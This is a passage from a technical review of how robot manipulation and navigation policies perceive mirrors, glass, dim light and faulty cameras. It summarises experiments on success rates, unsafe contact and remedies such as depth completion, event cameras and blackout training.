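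Policies also struggled to use a mirror to find objects they couldn't see directly. When a screen hid the real objects from the main camera but left their reflections visible, WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 never completed the task. Astra reached the real cups every time but completed the task in only one of five rollouts. Telling the policies that they were looking at reflections did not consistently improve their performance.

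Mirrors also lowered success rates on a real robot arm. π0.5 succeeded in 77.5% of trials with no mirror, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% with a mirrored tabletop. A second policy, FastWAM, succeeded in 60%, 30% and 10% under the same conditions. Each policy stacked blocks in 8 of 10 trials on the ordinary table and in none on the mirrored one. The effect depended on the task, however, and π0.5 put produce in a basket just as reliably with an upright mirror as without one.

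A robot might avoid these mistakes by detecting the mirror first. Several programs can outline mirrors in an image, but an outline alone may not help much. When Yin and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B outlines drawn by people, its overall accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 31.3%. The best of the ten models they tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 40.1% with both outlines and depth, while people scored between 85% and 91%. With the mirror marked, a model still has to work out which real object each reflection belongs to and where that object is.

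### Glass doors and walls

A mobile robot usually has a simpler problem, because it only needs to treat the glass as a wall. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GlassGuard*, describe a system that combines a camera with lidar:

1. A vision model outlines each piece of glass in the camera image.
2. Software looks for the surrounding frame in the lidar data, since frames reflect laser light more reliably than glass, and proposes flat panes that would fit it.
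3. It compares each pane's angle with the edges of the outline and rejects poor matches.
4. It adds the remaining panes to the map as walls, and removes them if later views contradict them.

The team tested the system on recordings from 2.1 kilometres of driving through nine indoor and outdoor scenes. It marked 85% of the glass at some point. For glass within two metres of the robot, the map was correct 89% of the time when divided into one-metre cubes and 81% of the time with half-metre cubes. A robot relying on this map could therefore still be close to glass that the map doesn't show.

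Marking more glass tends to create false walls. An earlier method, MonoGlass3D, covered 98% of the glass within two metres, but its map wrongly marked about 290 cubes of space as blocked at a time, compared with about 15 for GlassGuard. That many errors can leave a robot with no route. GlassGuard takes about 0.7 seconds per image and assumes flat, nearly vertical panes. The GlassGuard paper shows example routes that avoid glass but does not measure how often a robot using the system would crash.

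Ghosts cause the opposite problem by making a robot react to people who aren't there. In *Ghost-FWL*, Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) found that a standard detector labelled 67.9% of ghost reflections near glass as pedestrians. Ordinary lidars output only the strongest returns from each pulse, but the team used the full record of returning light to identify and delete ghosts, which cut that share to 1.3%. Deleting the ghosts also reduced the average error in the robot's estimated position from 72 to 25 centimetres.

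The method needs raw data that commercial lidars don't usually provide, and the team tested it only on glass in clear weather. A filter like this would be dangerous if it also deleted real people standing behind the glass, and the false-pedestrian rate doesn't measure whether this one does.

Ultrasound can detect obstacles whether or not they are transparent. In *Saranga* (2026), a palm-sized drone using ultrasound succeeded in 17 of 22 flights among transparent plastic walls.

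### Picking up glass and metal objects

A robot arm needs to know a drinking glass's shape to grip it, so it can't treat the glass simply as an obstacle. Most research tries to repair the depth map first, which is called depth completion. *ClearGrasp* (2019), an influential early system, used a colour image and a faulty depth map to estimate which areas were transparent, which way their surfaces faced and where one object ended and another began. It then recalculated the distances in those areas. It was trained on more than 50,000 computer-generated images and improved grasping without further changes.

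*TransGraspNet* (2026) describes ClearGrasp as too slow for real-time grasping and explains why later methods still struggle. Many fill in missing depth readings from nearby correct ones, but a glass surface may provide almost none. They also assume that edges in the colour picture match physical edges in the scene, so a stripe on the wall behind a glass may cause the software to blend the glass into the background.

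Such errors can make a grasp unsafe as well as unsuccessful. *MIR-Depth* (2026) tested three earlier methods and found that their repaired maps led to planned grasps in which the gripper would hit the table or miss the hollow of a container. Its own method produced cleaner shapes but needs another program to outline each transparent object.

Still, depth completion often helps. *DCIRNet* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 44% improvement in grasp success on transparent and reflective objects, and *HDCNet* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an increase of up to 60%. Such figures depend heavily on how badly the raw sensor did with the chosen objects. The counts in *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026) are easier to interpret. A robot hand picked up a transparent cup in 12 of 20 attempts with raw depth and 16 of 20 with completed depth, a difference that could be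 due to chance. The gain was clearer for a transparent storage box, which the robot could not grasp at all with raw depth but grasped in half its attempts with completed depth.

Other systems avoid the faulty readings. *Trans2Occ* (2026) uses a colour image to estimate which small cubes of space an object fills, and plans the grasp from those. *Diffusion Knows Transparency* (2025) adapts a video-generating model to estimate depth. In real grasping trials on reflective, translucent and matte tabletops, the adapted model beat the other methods tested. It outputs only relative distances, so the trials used a printed marker to convert them to metres, and an error in that conversion would shift every grasp.

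A repaired map can also hide how little the sensor measured. *UA-Depth* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates both a distance and an uncertainty for every pixel. The system fills gaps with a learned estimate, scales it to match the sensor's readings and gives less weight to readings that fit poorly. Using the uncertainty values made proposed grasps more accurate.

For the policies that Rasool and colleagues tested, however, filling the gaps restored most of the benefit of depth only when the mask also marked the filled pixels as valid. Otherwise, the policies largely ignored depth. But the simulation filled each gap with the depth of the nearest valid pixel, which on a real glass may belong to the table behind it. A collision checker should therefore use a version of the map that still marks filled distances as estimates, even if the policy performs better without those marks.

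## What does poor light do to a robot's vision, and what restores it?

In a dim room, a camera has trouble with even ordinary objects, because too little light reaches the sensor to separate a cup clearly from the table behind it. Most cameras compensate automatically, so a robot in a dark room may still receive bright images. But this compensation has drawbacks, and no camera setting can remove a hard shadow.

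### Why dim images are noisy

Light arrives as photons, individual particles that reach the sensor at random moments. Each pixel converts some of them into electrons, and the camera measures how many have built up by the end of the exposure. If the average count is N, the actual count typically varies by about √N from one picture to the next, even when nothing in the scene changes. Engineers call this variation photon noise. The camera's electronics add read noise, r, an error of a few electrons that is the same in bright and dim light. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the count with the combined error:

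SNR = N / √(N + r²)

With a read noise of r = 5 electrons, a pixel that collects 1,000 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about 31, and one that collects 20 has an SNR of about 3.

Suppose under a good lamp a pixel on the cup collects 1,000 electrons and its neighbour on the table collects 750. The difference of 250 is far larger than the error of about 30 in each count. With a fiftieth of the light, the counts fall to 20 and 15, and the difference of 5 is smaller than the error of 6 or 7 in each, so those two pixels alone no longer show the edge of the cup. Software can still find the edge by averaging many pixels along it, so a large cup stays visible in dimmer light than its thin handle.

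Brightening a dark image after it is taken multiplies the errors along with the signal. It also can't recover differences between pixels that the camera rounded to the same value or recorded as pure black. *RawVLA* (Liu et al.) added noise to simulated images and then restored their normal brightness. Vision-language-action models tolerated a little noise, but their success rates fell quickly once the noise became moderate.

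### What it costs to brighten the image

A camera can compensate for dim light with a longer exposure, a higher gain or a wider aperture.

A longer exposure collects more photons. Making it ten times longer raises the count from 20 electrons to 200 and the SNR from 3 to about 13, but anything that moves during the exposure leaves a smear. An arm moving at half a metre a second travels 5 millimetres in 10 milliseconds and 50 millimetres in 100 milliseconds. With a focal length of 600 pixels and a cup 60 centimetres away, those distances cover 5 and 50 pixels. The smear affects the whole image if the camera is on a moving wrist, but only the moving parts of the scene if the camera is fixed. A 100-millisecond exposure also limits the camera to ten pictures a second, and the earliest light in each picture is 100 milliseconds old when the exposure ends.

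Zhai, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *E-VLA*, tested how much blur a small robot arm with a single wrist camera could tolerate when picking up an object and putting it in a cup. Its policy scored 100% with a 100-millisecond exposure, 85% at 200 milliseconds, 40% at 300 and zero at 1,000. The team changed the lighting along with the exposure, so blur may not explain the whole decline. The arm also stopped to compute each chunk of actions, so the camera probably took some pictures while nearly still.

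Gain amplifies the signal the sensor has already collected. It adds no blur, but the signal-to-noise ratio hardly improves because the sensor collects no extra light. High gain can also push the brightness of a lamp or a shiny kettle past the largest value the camera can record.

A wider aperture lets in more light without adding motion blur or noise, but it narrows the range of distances in focus. This is awkward for a wrist camera, which must capture the cup clearly both from across the table and from a few centimetres away. Many robot cameras have a fixed aperture, so their designers must choose it in advance. Zhai and colleagues used an f/1.8 lens, while the wrist cameras in the RawVLA tests had f/4 lenses, which give the sensor about a fifth as much light from the same scene.

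### Glare, hard shadows and sudden changes

Each pixel has a maximum value, and anything brighter comes out white. Glare on a tray can therefore erase the edge of a cup as completely as darkness can. A shorter exposure recovers the bright area but darkens everything else, so one setting may not suit both a sunny window and the shadow under a table. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, π0.5's success rate fell from 97% in normal light to 76% in overexposed scenes and 22% in extremely overexposed ones.

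Strong shadows can disrupt a robot more than dim light. In *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple policy on demonstrations under ordinary white light, using one fixed camera. A real arm then had to put a plastic pear on a plate and fit a square nut over a peg, with 20 attempts at each task under each kind of light. In dim light, the arm still reached the pear every time and the nut 19 times, but it completed the nut task in 55% of attempts, compared with 85% under white light. When a lamp at the side cast strong shadows, it never reached either object. A patch of blue light was almost as harmful. The arm often went straight to the plate or peg without picking anything up.

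That policy had no wrist camera, and newer policies may perform better. Still, the difference is far too large to be chance. It also makes sense, because automatic exposure can correct an image that is dim all over but can't move a shadow or remove the false edge it creates.

Sudden changes in light cause a different problem. When a mobile robot leaves a dim corridor for a sunny hall, automatic exposure usually needs several frames to settle, and until then the images may be almost entirely white. Adjusting too quickly can also cause harm, because brightness may then jump from one image to the next. Liu and colleagues show a simulated run in which software that processed each image separately caused such jumps and the robot failed. RawVLA, which bases its settings partly on earlier images, kept the brightness steady and the robot succeeded. One run can't show how common the problem is.

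### A dark room does not always mean a dark image

Two experiments with nearly identical low-cost arms appear to disagree about how much dim light matters.

Zhai and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure at 10 milliseconds and its gain, so the images darkened with the room and were almost completely black at 25 lux. They trained a policy based on SmolVLA, a small VLA, on demonstrations at 200, 100, 75 and 40 lux. Using camera images alone, it scored 100% at 75 lux, 80% at 40, 35% at 30 and zero at 25. The scoring gave partial credit for picking up the object without placing it. A larger model, π0.5, also did poorly in the dimmest conditions, scoring 52.5% at 30 lux and 10% at 25.

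In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) ran four policies, again including SmolVLA and π0.5, at about 519 lux and then at about 45 lux. They succeeded in 20 of 40 rollouts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. The light at each camera fell by about 90%, but with both set to automatic exposure, the average pixel value fell by only 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera.

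Both results can be right, because Zhai and colleagues tested a policy on dark images, while Cowling tested a policy and a self-adjusting camera together in a dark room. The light levels also barely overlap. The light in Cowling's workspace never fell below 41 lux, and Zhai and colleagues' policy still scored 80% at 40 lux.

Unlike Cowling's policy, however, that one was trained in dim light. A fairer comparison is with a version that Zhai and colleagues trained only at 200 lux. It scored 100% at 100 lux, 65% at 75 lux and 30% at 40 lux. At roughly the same light level, a robot with fixed exposure lost most of its performance, while robots with automatic exposure lost little or none. The comparison is loose because the cameras and tasks differed.

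A 100-millisecond exposure at 20 lux collects as much light as a 10-millisecond exposure at 200 lux. Zhai and colleagues' policy scored 100% in their blur test with a 100-millisecond exposure. A longer exposure might therefore have prevented much of the collapse, at least for an arm that pauses often.

Cowling's study is weaker evidence than its headline figure suggests. It had no control with the exposure locked, so the role of automatic exposure is an inference from the recorded images and from settings that Cowling read after the experiment. Each policy had only ten rollouts at each light level, so a real fall from 70% to 40% would reach statistical significance only about 12% of the time. The pooled result is more informative, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a 23-point loss to a 19-point gain, and Cowling doesn't rule out a 10-point loss. Cowling also tested the two conditions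 on different days, and the light differed in colour and direction.

Small tests like these are noisy. Cowling accidentally ran one policy twice in low light, ten minutes apart. It succeeded in seven of ten trials both times, but the outcome was the same at only six of the ten ball positions.

Modest darkening can coincide with a large drop in a robot's success rate. In *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced overhead lights with dimmer lamps at the side, which darkened the scene camera's images by 27% and the wrist camera's by 35%. The success rate of Diffusion Policy, a widely used method that generates movements by gradually refining random ones, fell from 87% to 23% across three real tasks, with ten attempts at each. The wrist images in Cowling's study darkened by 19% with no measurable effect, so dimness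 alone probably doesn't explain a drop this large. The light's new direction and the resulting shadows are a likely part of the cause, as they were for Jin and colleagues.

Simulated tests such as LIBERO-Plus change the rendered picture directly, so they leave out the correction a real camera would make. Cowling suggests this may partly explain why lighting ranks among the most damaging changes in some simulated tests.

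Automatic camera settings may slightly lower the success rate of a policy trained with fixed settings, because they produce images unlike those it was trained on. In *LEGS* (2026), a humanoid succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts with the fixed exposure and colour settings for which its policy was calibrated, and in 18 of 60 with automatic settings. The difference could easily be due to chance.

### Processing the sensor's raw data

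Most cameras discard some of the sensor's measurements when they produce a finished picture. RawVLA instead starts with the raw measurements and converts them into a picture that suits the robot's policy:

1. It combines the latest frame with the five before it, which reduces random noise. Plain averaging would blur a moving arm, so the program gives less weight to details that changed between frames.
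2. A small neural network estimates the brightness and colour of the scene, taking its own previous settings into account.
3. The network chooses the brightness, colour balance and contrast for the new picture. It can brighten the picture by up to 64 times.
4. The policy receives the result and acts on it as usual.

Liu and colleagues trained only the image processing and left the policy unchanged. Their main aim was to bring the policy's actions closer to those in the demonstrations, but they also rewarded images with normal brightness and colour. Without these extra rewards, the method failed completely in simulated low light.

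On a real two-armed robot running π0.5, the team made 50 attempts at each of four tasks. In low light, the average success rate was zero with the default processing and 66.5% with RawVLA. RawVLA's low-light results ranged from 92% for picking up and placing objects to 30% for stacking blocks and covering them with a cup. In normal light, RawVLA did almost as well as the default processing, averaging 75% compared with 76.5%.

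The default processing was a fixed pipeline that did not adapt to the dark, so the test shows that RawVLA works much better than leaving dark images uncorrected, but not how much it improves on ordinary automatic exposure. RawVLA also can't fully make up for the lack of light. In simulation, it raised π0.5's success rate from 60% to 89% in low light and from 4% to 39% in extremely low light, so most attempts in the darkest scenes still failed.

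Software can also brighten images after the camera takes them, with mixed results. In Yang and colleagues' tests on a real robot, a brightening program called Zero-DCE reduced the success rate in normal light from 87% to 10%. They attribute the drop to the program altering well-exposed images that the robot's policy could already use. Zhai and colleagues had better results with another program, RetinexNet, after training their policy on brightened images. RetinexNet raised the policy's score at 30 lux from 35% to 80%, but at 20 lux the score reached only 10% because the original images contained almost no information.

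### Cameras that record changes

An event camera records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. Each pixel works independently and sends a signal, called an event, when the brightness at that point changes enough. Because the pixels don't collect light over a shared exposure, fast movement causes much less blur, and the sensor works across a very wide range of light levels.

Zhai and colleagues used a wrist camera that recorded both ordinary images and events, and tested two ways of giving the events to the policy. The simpler one drew recent events on top of the ordinary image. The other used a small added network, called an adapter, to merge the events with the image features inside the policy. The table gives scores in percent for the pick-and-place task.

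| Light (lux) | Image only | Image brightened with RetinexNet | Events drawn on image | Event adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 35 | 70 | 85 | 85 | 95 |
| 30 | 35 | 80 | 75 | 90 |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 65 | 90 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 90 |

The adapter still scored 80% at 4 lux. Its score dropped sharply only at about 2 lux, where noise began to obscure the real events. The adapter also helped with blur, raising the pick-and-place score from 40% to 85% with a 300-millisecond exposure. With a one-second exposure, the score was still only 25%.

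Part of the benefit came from training in dim light. The adapter version trained only at 200 lux still scored 70% at 30 lux and 45% at 20 lux, while the image-only policy scored zero at both. *Event-VLA* (2026) also reports higher success rates in near-dark real-world settings after adding an event camera to a VLA.

Event cameras record changes in brightness, so they give little information about an object's colour. When the robot had to sort objects by colour, the adapter's score fell from 97.5% at 75 lux to 70% at 20 lux, mostly because the robot put objects in the wrong cup. A stationary camera facing a stationary scene also produces almost no events, so a paused robot that relied on events alone could miss a hand resting on the table. Stacking remained difficult too, because the block in the gripper hid the target from the wrist camera.

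The image-only policy in these tests used images taken with a fixed 10-millisecond exposure. Nobody has yet shown how much an event camera adds to an ordinary camera that can adjust itself, which would be the more useful comparison for someone buying a robot.

### Lamps, infrared and touch

Adding a lamp is often the simplest remedy, because it gives the sensor more light without blur or extra gain. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) tested the same trained policies in dim and bright light. The bright setting was 508 to 725 lux, close to the level in the demonstrations, and the dim setting was usually about half that. Five versions of Diffusion Policy started moving in 2 of 50 dim rollouts and 16 of 50 bright ones, and their successes rose from 2 to 8. SmolVLA did not improve, with 15 successes in dim light and 10 in bright light.

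Diffusion Policy failed to move mainly because of its training demonstrations, not because of poor light. The demonstrations began with a few seconds in which the operator kept the arm still, and the policy apparently learned to do the same. After Cowling cut out those seconds and retrained the policy, it failed to start in 15 of 150 dim rollouts, compared with 106 of 110 before. Varying only the lighting would not have revealed this cause.

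A badly placed lamp can also worsen a robot's vision by adding glare and shadows, as Jin and colleagues' side light did. A lamp mounted on the gripper casts shadows that move with the arm. Matching the position and colour of the lights used in training is safer than simply adding more light. Doubling the distance from a small lamp leaves about a quarter of the light, which is a minor issue for an arm at a table but a major one for a vehicle at night.

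Infrared lamps let a suitable camera see in a room that looks dark to people, but the pictures have no normal colour, so a policy trained on colour images may not work with them. Many depth sensors project their own infrared light, which can make them much less dependent on room lighting. Outdoors, though, infrared from the sun can overwhelm the sensor's light. Yang and colleagues tested DP3, a policy that uses a cloud of three-dimensional points without colour. It moved a piece of fruit in 10 of 10 attempts in normal light and 9 of 10 under dim side lamps, while Diffusion Policy fell from 9 to 2. But DP3 succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts at each of two tasks that required recognising colours, even in normal light.

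Touch sensors can help once the gripper makes contact. *ForeTac-VLA* (2026) reports an average success rate of 80% in low light for a policy with touch sensing, compared with 40% for a VLA without it. Most of that advantage already existed in normal light, where the rates work out to 95% and about 59%. Poor light lowered the success rate by 15 points with touch and 19 without, so touch made the robot better overall but only slightly less sensitive to the dark. Touch sensors also can't detect an obstacle before contact.

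### Training a policy for different light

Developers can prepare a policy for new lighting by varying the training images, but this works only if images taken in that lighting still contain the information the policy needs. When Zhai and colleagues darkened and blurred 80% of their training data, the average score across six light levels rose only from 48% to 52%, and the score at 20 lux remained zero.

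More realistic changes can help with shadows. Jin and colleagues took ten demonstrations, estimated the shapes and materials in each scene, and generated new versions under six kinds of light. With these added to the training data, the arm reached the nut in 90% of attempts under the side light, up from zero, and completed the task in 40%. It still never completed the pear task under that light. The generated lighting imitated the test conditions, so the result doesn't show that the policy would work under other lighting. Under intense coloured light of 4,600 lux, the arm often hovered just above the object without picking it up, perhaps because of strong reflections.

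Real recordings avoid some of the errors in generated lighting. *RoboLight* (2026) provides 2,800 robot demonstrations recorded under lights of different colours, directions and strengths, including one set at 140 lux and another at 1,400.

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) found that varying the colours in training images made policies less sensitive to lighting but also taught them to ignore colour, so they did worse when they had to tell objects apart by colour. Varying the colours while preserving each object's hue reduced the problem.

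Yang and colleagues instead changed the policy itself. Their system, CARROT, makes eight copies of each image at different brightness levels, processes them all with the same filters, and keeps the strongest response at each point in the image. If the whole scene becomes slightly darker, the responses only change order, so the strongest one stays the same. This is guaranteed only for certain uniform changes that leave no pixel completely black or white, but CARROT also did well under the dim side lamps. It succeeded in 73% of real attempts, compared with 23% for the standard Diffusion Policy, and performed no worse in normal light.

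### When a robot moves anyway

A robot that can't see well may stay still. In Liu and colleagues' low-light tests, the images from the default processing were almost black, and the arms never started. The success rate was zero, but an arm that doesn't move is unlikely to hit anyone. A partly readable image can be more dangerous, because the robot may act on a wrong estimate of where things are.

In *U-DiT Policy*, Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025) compared their own policy, U-DiT, with a standard version of Diffusion Policy in normal light, weak light and complete darkness. Each policy had five attempts at each task in each condition.

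| Task and policy | Normal light | Weak light | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a block, Diffusion Policy | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Stack a block, U-DiT | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Close a laptop, Diffusion Policy | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Close a laptop, U-DiT | 5 | 3 | 1 |

In weak light, Diffusion Policy often pressed the gripper down too far while trying to close a prop laptop, and damaged it. Wu and colleagues don't report the force or the light level, and five attempts are too few to estimate how often this would happen. The policy also pressed too hard in good light when they changed the background. This suggests that it misjudged the lid's height whenever the scene looked unfamiliar, and that weak light was only one cause.

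## How does a bad image become a dangerous movement?

The rollout in which Diffusion Policy damaged a laptop would probably appear in a results table as a failure, the same as one in which the arm never moved. So to learn which camera faults are dangerous, researchers have to record what the robot touched, how hard it pressed and what it dropped.

### Two faults that ruin the task

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) did this for two simple faults. In a camera blackout, the policy receives a black image, as it might if a hand covered the lens. In a camera freeze, it keeps receiving the image from the moment the fault began, as it might if the camera's connection stalled. They tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from the chip maker NVIDIA, on simulated tabletop tasks from LIBERO. Each policy used a scene camera and a wrist camera, and only one camera failed at a time. The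 fault began either at the start of the rollout or shortly after the gripper closed.

They ran 150 rollouts for each combination and took these measurements, among others:

- Contact is the share of time the robot spent touching anything other than the target and the table. Some of it can be intentional, such as touching the plate on which the target belongs.
- Disturbance means that an object other than the target moved more than 2 centimetres and stayed there for about a third of a second.
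- Sustained high force means a contact force above 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object, for at least a quarter of a second.
- Excessive speed means that a joint of the arm exceeded the manufacturer's limit.
- A drop means that the fingers lost an object they had lifted and it fell more than 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. Suh and colleagues counted drops only when the fault began after the gripper closed.

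The table shows what happened to π0.5 when the fault began at the start, in percent of rollouts.

| Fault | Completed the task | Disturbed another object | Sustained high force | Excessive joint speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera, blackout | 23.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera, freeze | 2.7 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 85.3 |
| Wrist camera, blackout | 21.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
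| Wrist camera, freeze | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 |

The robot succeeded in 21.3% of rollouts when its wrist camera went black and in none when the image froze. The frozen image also made its movements more dangerous. With the black image, the robot disturbed other objects in 5.3% of rollouts and never pressed hard for long. With the frozen image, it disturbed them in 42.7% of rollouts and pressed hard in 36%. Contact rose from 1.4% of the time to 19.5%.

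Differences in rollout length can't explain much of this difference. Failed rollouts last longer than successful ones, which gives a robot more time to hit something, but nearly four-fifths of the blackout rollouts also failed and ran to the time limit. GR00T followed the same pattern with a wrist fault from the start. It succeeded in 8% of rollouts under blackout and none under freeze, and the share with excessive joint speed was 3.3% under blackout and 82% under freeze.

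### How an old image misdirects the arm

If the wrist camera freezes when the cup is 20 centimetres ahead, the policy at first correctly commands a movement toward the cup. When the gripper reaches the cup, the image still shows it 20 centimetres away, so the policy may command more movement in the same direction. Normally the policy uses each new image to correct its last command, but it can't do this with a frozen image, which still looks like a normal view of the scene.

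Suh and colleagues measured this drift by comparing the direction of each command with that of the command at the same moment in a matching fault-free rollout. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For π0.5 with a frozen wrist image, the median similarity was 1.00 during the first second but −0.10 between 2.5 and 4 seconds, when the commands no longer had any useful relation to the normal ones. With a black wrist image, the median fell only from 0.99 to 0.74.

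The comparison is imperfect because once two rollouts diverge, the arms are in different places and may need to move in different directions. But the same problem applies to blackout, where the drift was much smaller. The average movement command was about the same size under both wrist faults, so the frozen image did not simply make the robot move more.

An arm that goes the wrong way may also keep pushing once it hits something, because the policy may not respond to contact forces. Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) call this a force failure in *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*. They gave a VLA information about current contact and recent forces, and trained it to make finer corrections. In almost 2,500 real rollouts, average success on five tasks involving contact was 66%, compared with 41% for the best earlier method.

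In the policies that Suh and colleagues tested, proprioception covered the gripper's position and angle and the positions of its fingers, but not force. If the arm was blocked, the only sign would therefore be that the gripper had stopped moving, while the way ahead still looked clear in the image.

The danger seems to build over several seconds. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper closed, a frozen image eventually caused more excessive joint speed than a black one, but little or none of the difference appeared in the first 2.5 seconds. A program that quickly detected the frozen image might therefore have time to stop the arm.

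### Why a black image can still be dangerous

A robot already holding something can do more damage when its camera image goes black than when it freezes on an old frame. Suh and colleagues trained separate versions of each policy with and without proprioception. In the versions without proprioception, blacking out the wrist camera after the gripper closed led π0.5 to drop the object in 28.7% of rollouts and GR00T in 42.7%. When the image froze at the same stage instead, both rates were 6.7%.

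Gripper commands help explain the difference. In normal rollouts, the policies closed the gripper around the time of the grasp and kept it closed until the task was done. Under blackout, the commands switched between open and closed more often. A frozen image from just after the grasp probably still shows the object between the fingers, which would support the correct command to keep holding it.

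Proprioception removed most of this risk. Drop rates under wrist blackout fell to 4% for π0.5 and 6.7% for GR00T, and the remaining differences from freeze could be due to chance. For a robot carrying hot coffee, this reduction may matter more than any result in the table above.

The timing of the fault also changes which camera matters most. After the gripper had closed, π0.5 still completed 77.3% of rollouts with a black wrist image and 69.3% with a frozen one. A frozen scene image at that stage cut its success rate to 6.7%, and a joint moved too fast in 41.3% of rollouts. Once the robot has the object, it apparently depends more on the scene camera to find where the object should go.

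### What the remaining sensors can replace

Proprioception also helped with the task, but mainly under blackout. When the wrist image was black from the start, proprioception raised π0.5's success rate from 0% to 21.3% and GR00T's from 0% to 8%. Under wrist freeze, success stayed at or near zero with or without proprioception, and π0.5's disturbance was slightly higher with it, at 42.7% compared with 37.3%.

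To test what visual information proprioception can replace, Suh and colleagues erased parts of one camera's image while leaving the simulated scene unchanged. When they erased most of the robot's arm and gripper from the scene view, π0.5 succeeded in 18.7% of rollouts without proprioception and 63.3% with it. When they erased the objects from the wrist view, it succeeded in 2.7% either way, even though the scene camera still showed them. Joint sensors can make up for not seeing the robot, but they don't measure where the objects are.

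Erasing objects from the wrist camera's image did more harm than blacking out the whole image. During roughly the first five seconds, π0.5 with proprioception disturbed another object in 20% of rollouts when the objects were missing from an otherwise clear image, compared with 2% when the image was black. Similarly, a plausible but wrong distance in a depth map can be worse than a gap.

Close to an object, a working camera is a weak safeguard against a faulty one if the policy has learned to rely on the faulty one. In another test, Suh and colleagues shifted the target by 3 centimetres in only one camera's image and measured how the policy's command changed, without carrying it out. When the gripper was within 6 centimetres of the target, shifting the wrist image typically changed π0.5's command 87% as much as shifting both images did. Shifting the scene image changed it only 3% as much.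 At 24 to 40 centimetres, the figures were 61% and 38%.

### The same faults on a real arm

Suh and colleagues then used π0.5 to control a real WidowX arm, a small research robot, in the task of putting a block in a bowl. They ran ten trials per condition, and the faults lasted from the start of each trial to the end.

The robot succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine with a black scene image and five with a frozen one. It failed every trial with either wrist fault. In two of the nine successes with the black scene image, it touched another object on the way, which never happened with working cameras. Without proprioception, it failed every trial with a scene fault.

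These trials support the simulation's finding that the wrist camera is critical, and they confirm that a successful trial can include unintended contact. They are much weaker evidence that a frozen image makes a real arm move violently. In simulation, a frozen image often drove joints toward the ends of their range, but this did not happen consistently on the real arm. Its controller limited the size of each step and kept the joints within set bounds, which may have prevented the most extreme movements.

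When the wrist camera was blacked out, the arm failed every time, with or without proprioception. But proprioception again made the movement safer, typically keeping the arm about 10 degrees from its nearest joint limit, compared with less than half a degree without it.

### Remedies that can increase contact

One remedy is to include black images in the policy's training. Suh and colleagues blacked out one camera's image in 20% of π0.5's training samples. Blackout training for the scene camera raised success under scene blackout from 22% to 94%. With frozen scene images, which the training had not included, success rose from 2.7% to 53% and disturbance fell from 25.3% of rollouts to about 6%. Blackout training for the wrist camera raised success from 20.7% to 73.3% under wrist blackout and from 0% to 30% under wrist freeze.

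Training for a fault in one camera did not protect against a fault in the other, and it could also increase contact. For a version of π0.5 without proprioception, training for wrist-camera faults reduced the time spent above joint speed limits when the wrist camera's image froze, but raised the share of time in contact from 5.9% to 10%. The robot still failed almost every rollout, so the extra contact came with no gain in success.

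The second remedy requires no retraining. If an image is completely black or exactly repeats the previous one, software replaces the features the policy would extract from it with average features from normal training images. Under scene blackout, this raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%, but it also raised the share of rollouts in which the robot disturbed another object from 6.7% to 13.3%.

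Suh and colleagues suggest that a black image suppresses movement, while the policy may treat the average features that replace it as a valid view and act on them. The robot then moves more freely with no more information about the scene. When the image was frozen from the start, the replacement removed misleading information, so success rose and disturbance fell. But when a wrist-camera fault began around the time of the grasp, the replacement reduced success, from 76.7% to 50.7% in the case of blackout. An engineer who chose between these remedies by success rate alone could make the robot more dangerous in some conditions.

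### Near misses as the image gets worse

Blackouts and frozen images are abrupt faults, but poor light or a blocked view often degrades an image gradually. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents 66 simulated tasks with hazards that include hot cookware, fragile objects and table edges. The tests record near misses as well as violations.

The software calculates a safety margin for each hazard at every step. For a hot pan, the margin is the gripper's distance from the pan minus the minimum safe distance. A negative margin is a violation, and a small positive one is a warning. Suppose the minimum distance is 5 centimetres and the warning zone extends 3 centimetres beyond it. A gripper 10 centimetres away is safe, one at 6 centimetres triggers a warning, and one at 4 centimetres is in violation. The software adds up a penalty for time spent below the warning threshold,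 and the penalty is higher when the robot is closer to the hazard.

Each rollout has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the robot completed the task and whether it committed a violation. The table gives the results as percentages for the four policies that Lyu and colleagues report in full. RDT is a large model designed for two-armed robots, and ACT is a smaller policy that learns by imitating demonstrations.

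| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42 | 6 | 37 | 15 | 12.5 |
| RDT | 30 | 10 | 34 | 26 | 25.0 |
| Diffusion Policy | 24 | 10 | 34 | 32 | 29.4 |
| ACT | 20 | 12 | 31 | 37 | 37.5 |

A robot that is bad at its task can still do harm. More than half of ACT's failures involved a violation, compared with 29% of OpenVLA-OFT's. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that safety depends on how well a policy perceives and controls, so a safety filter added afterwards won't be enough on its own.

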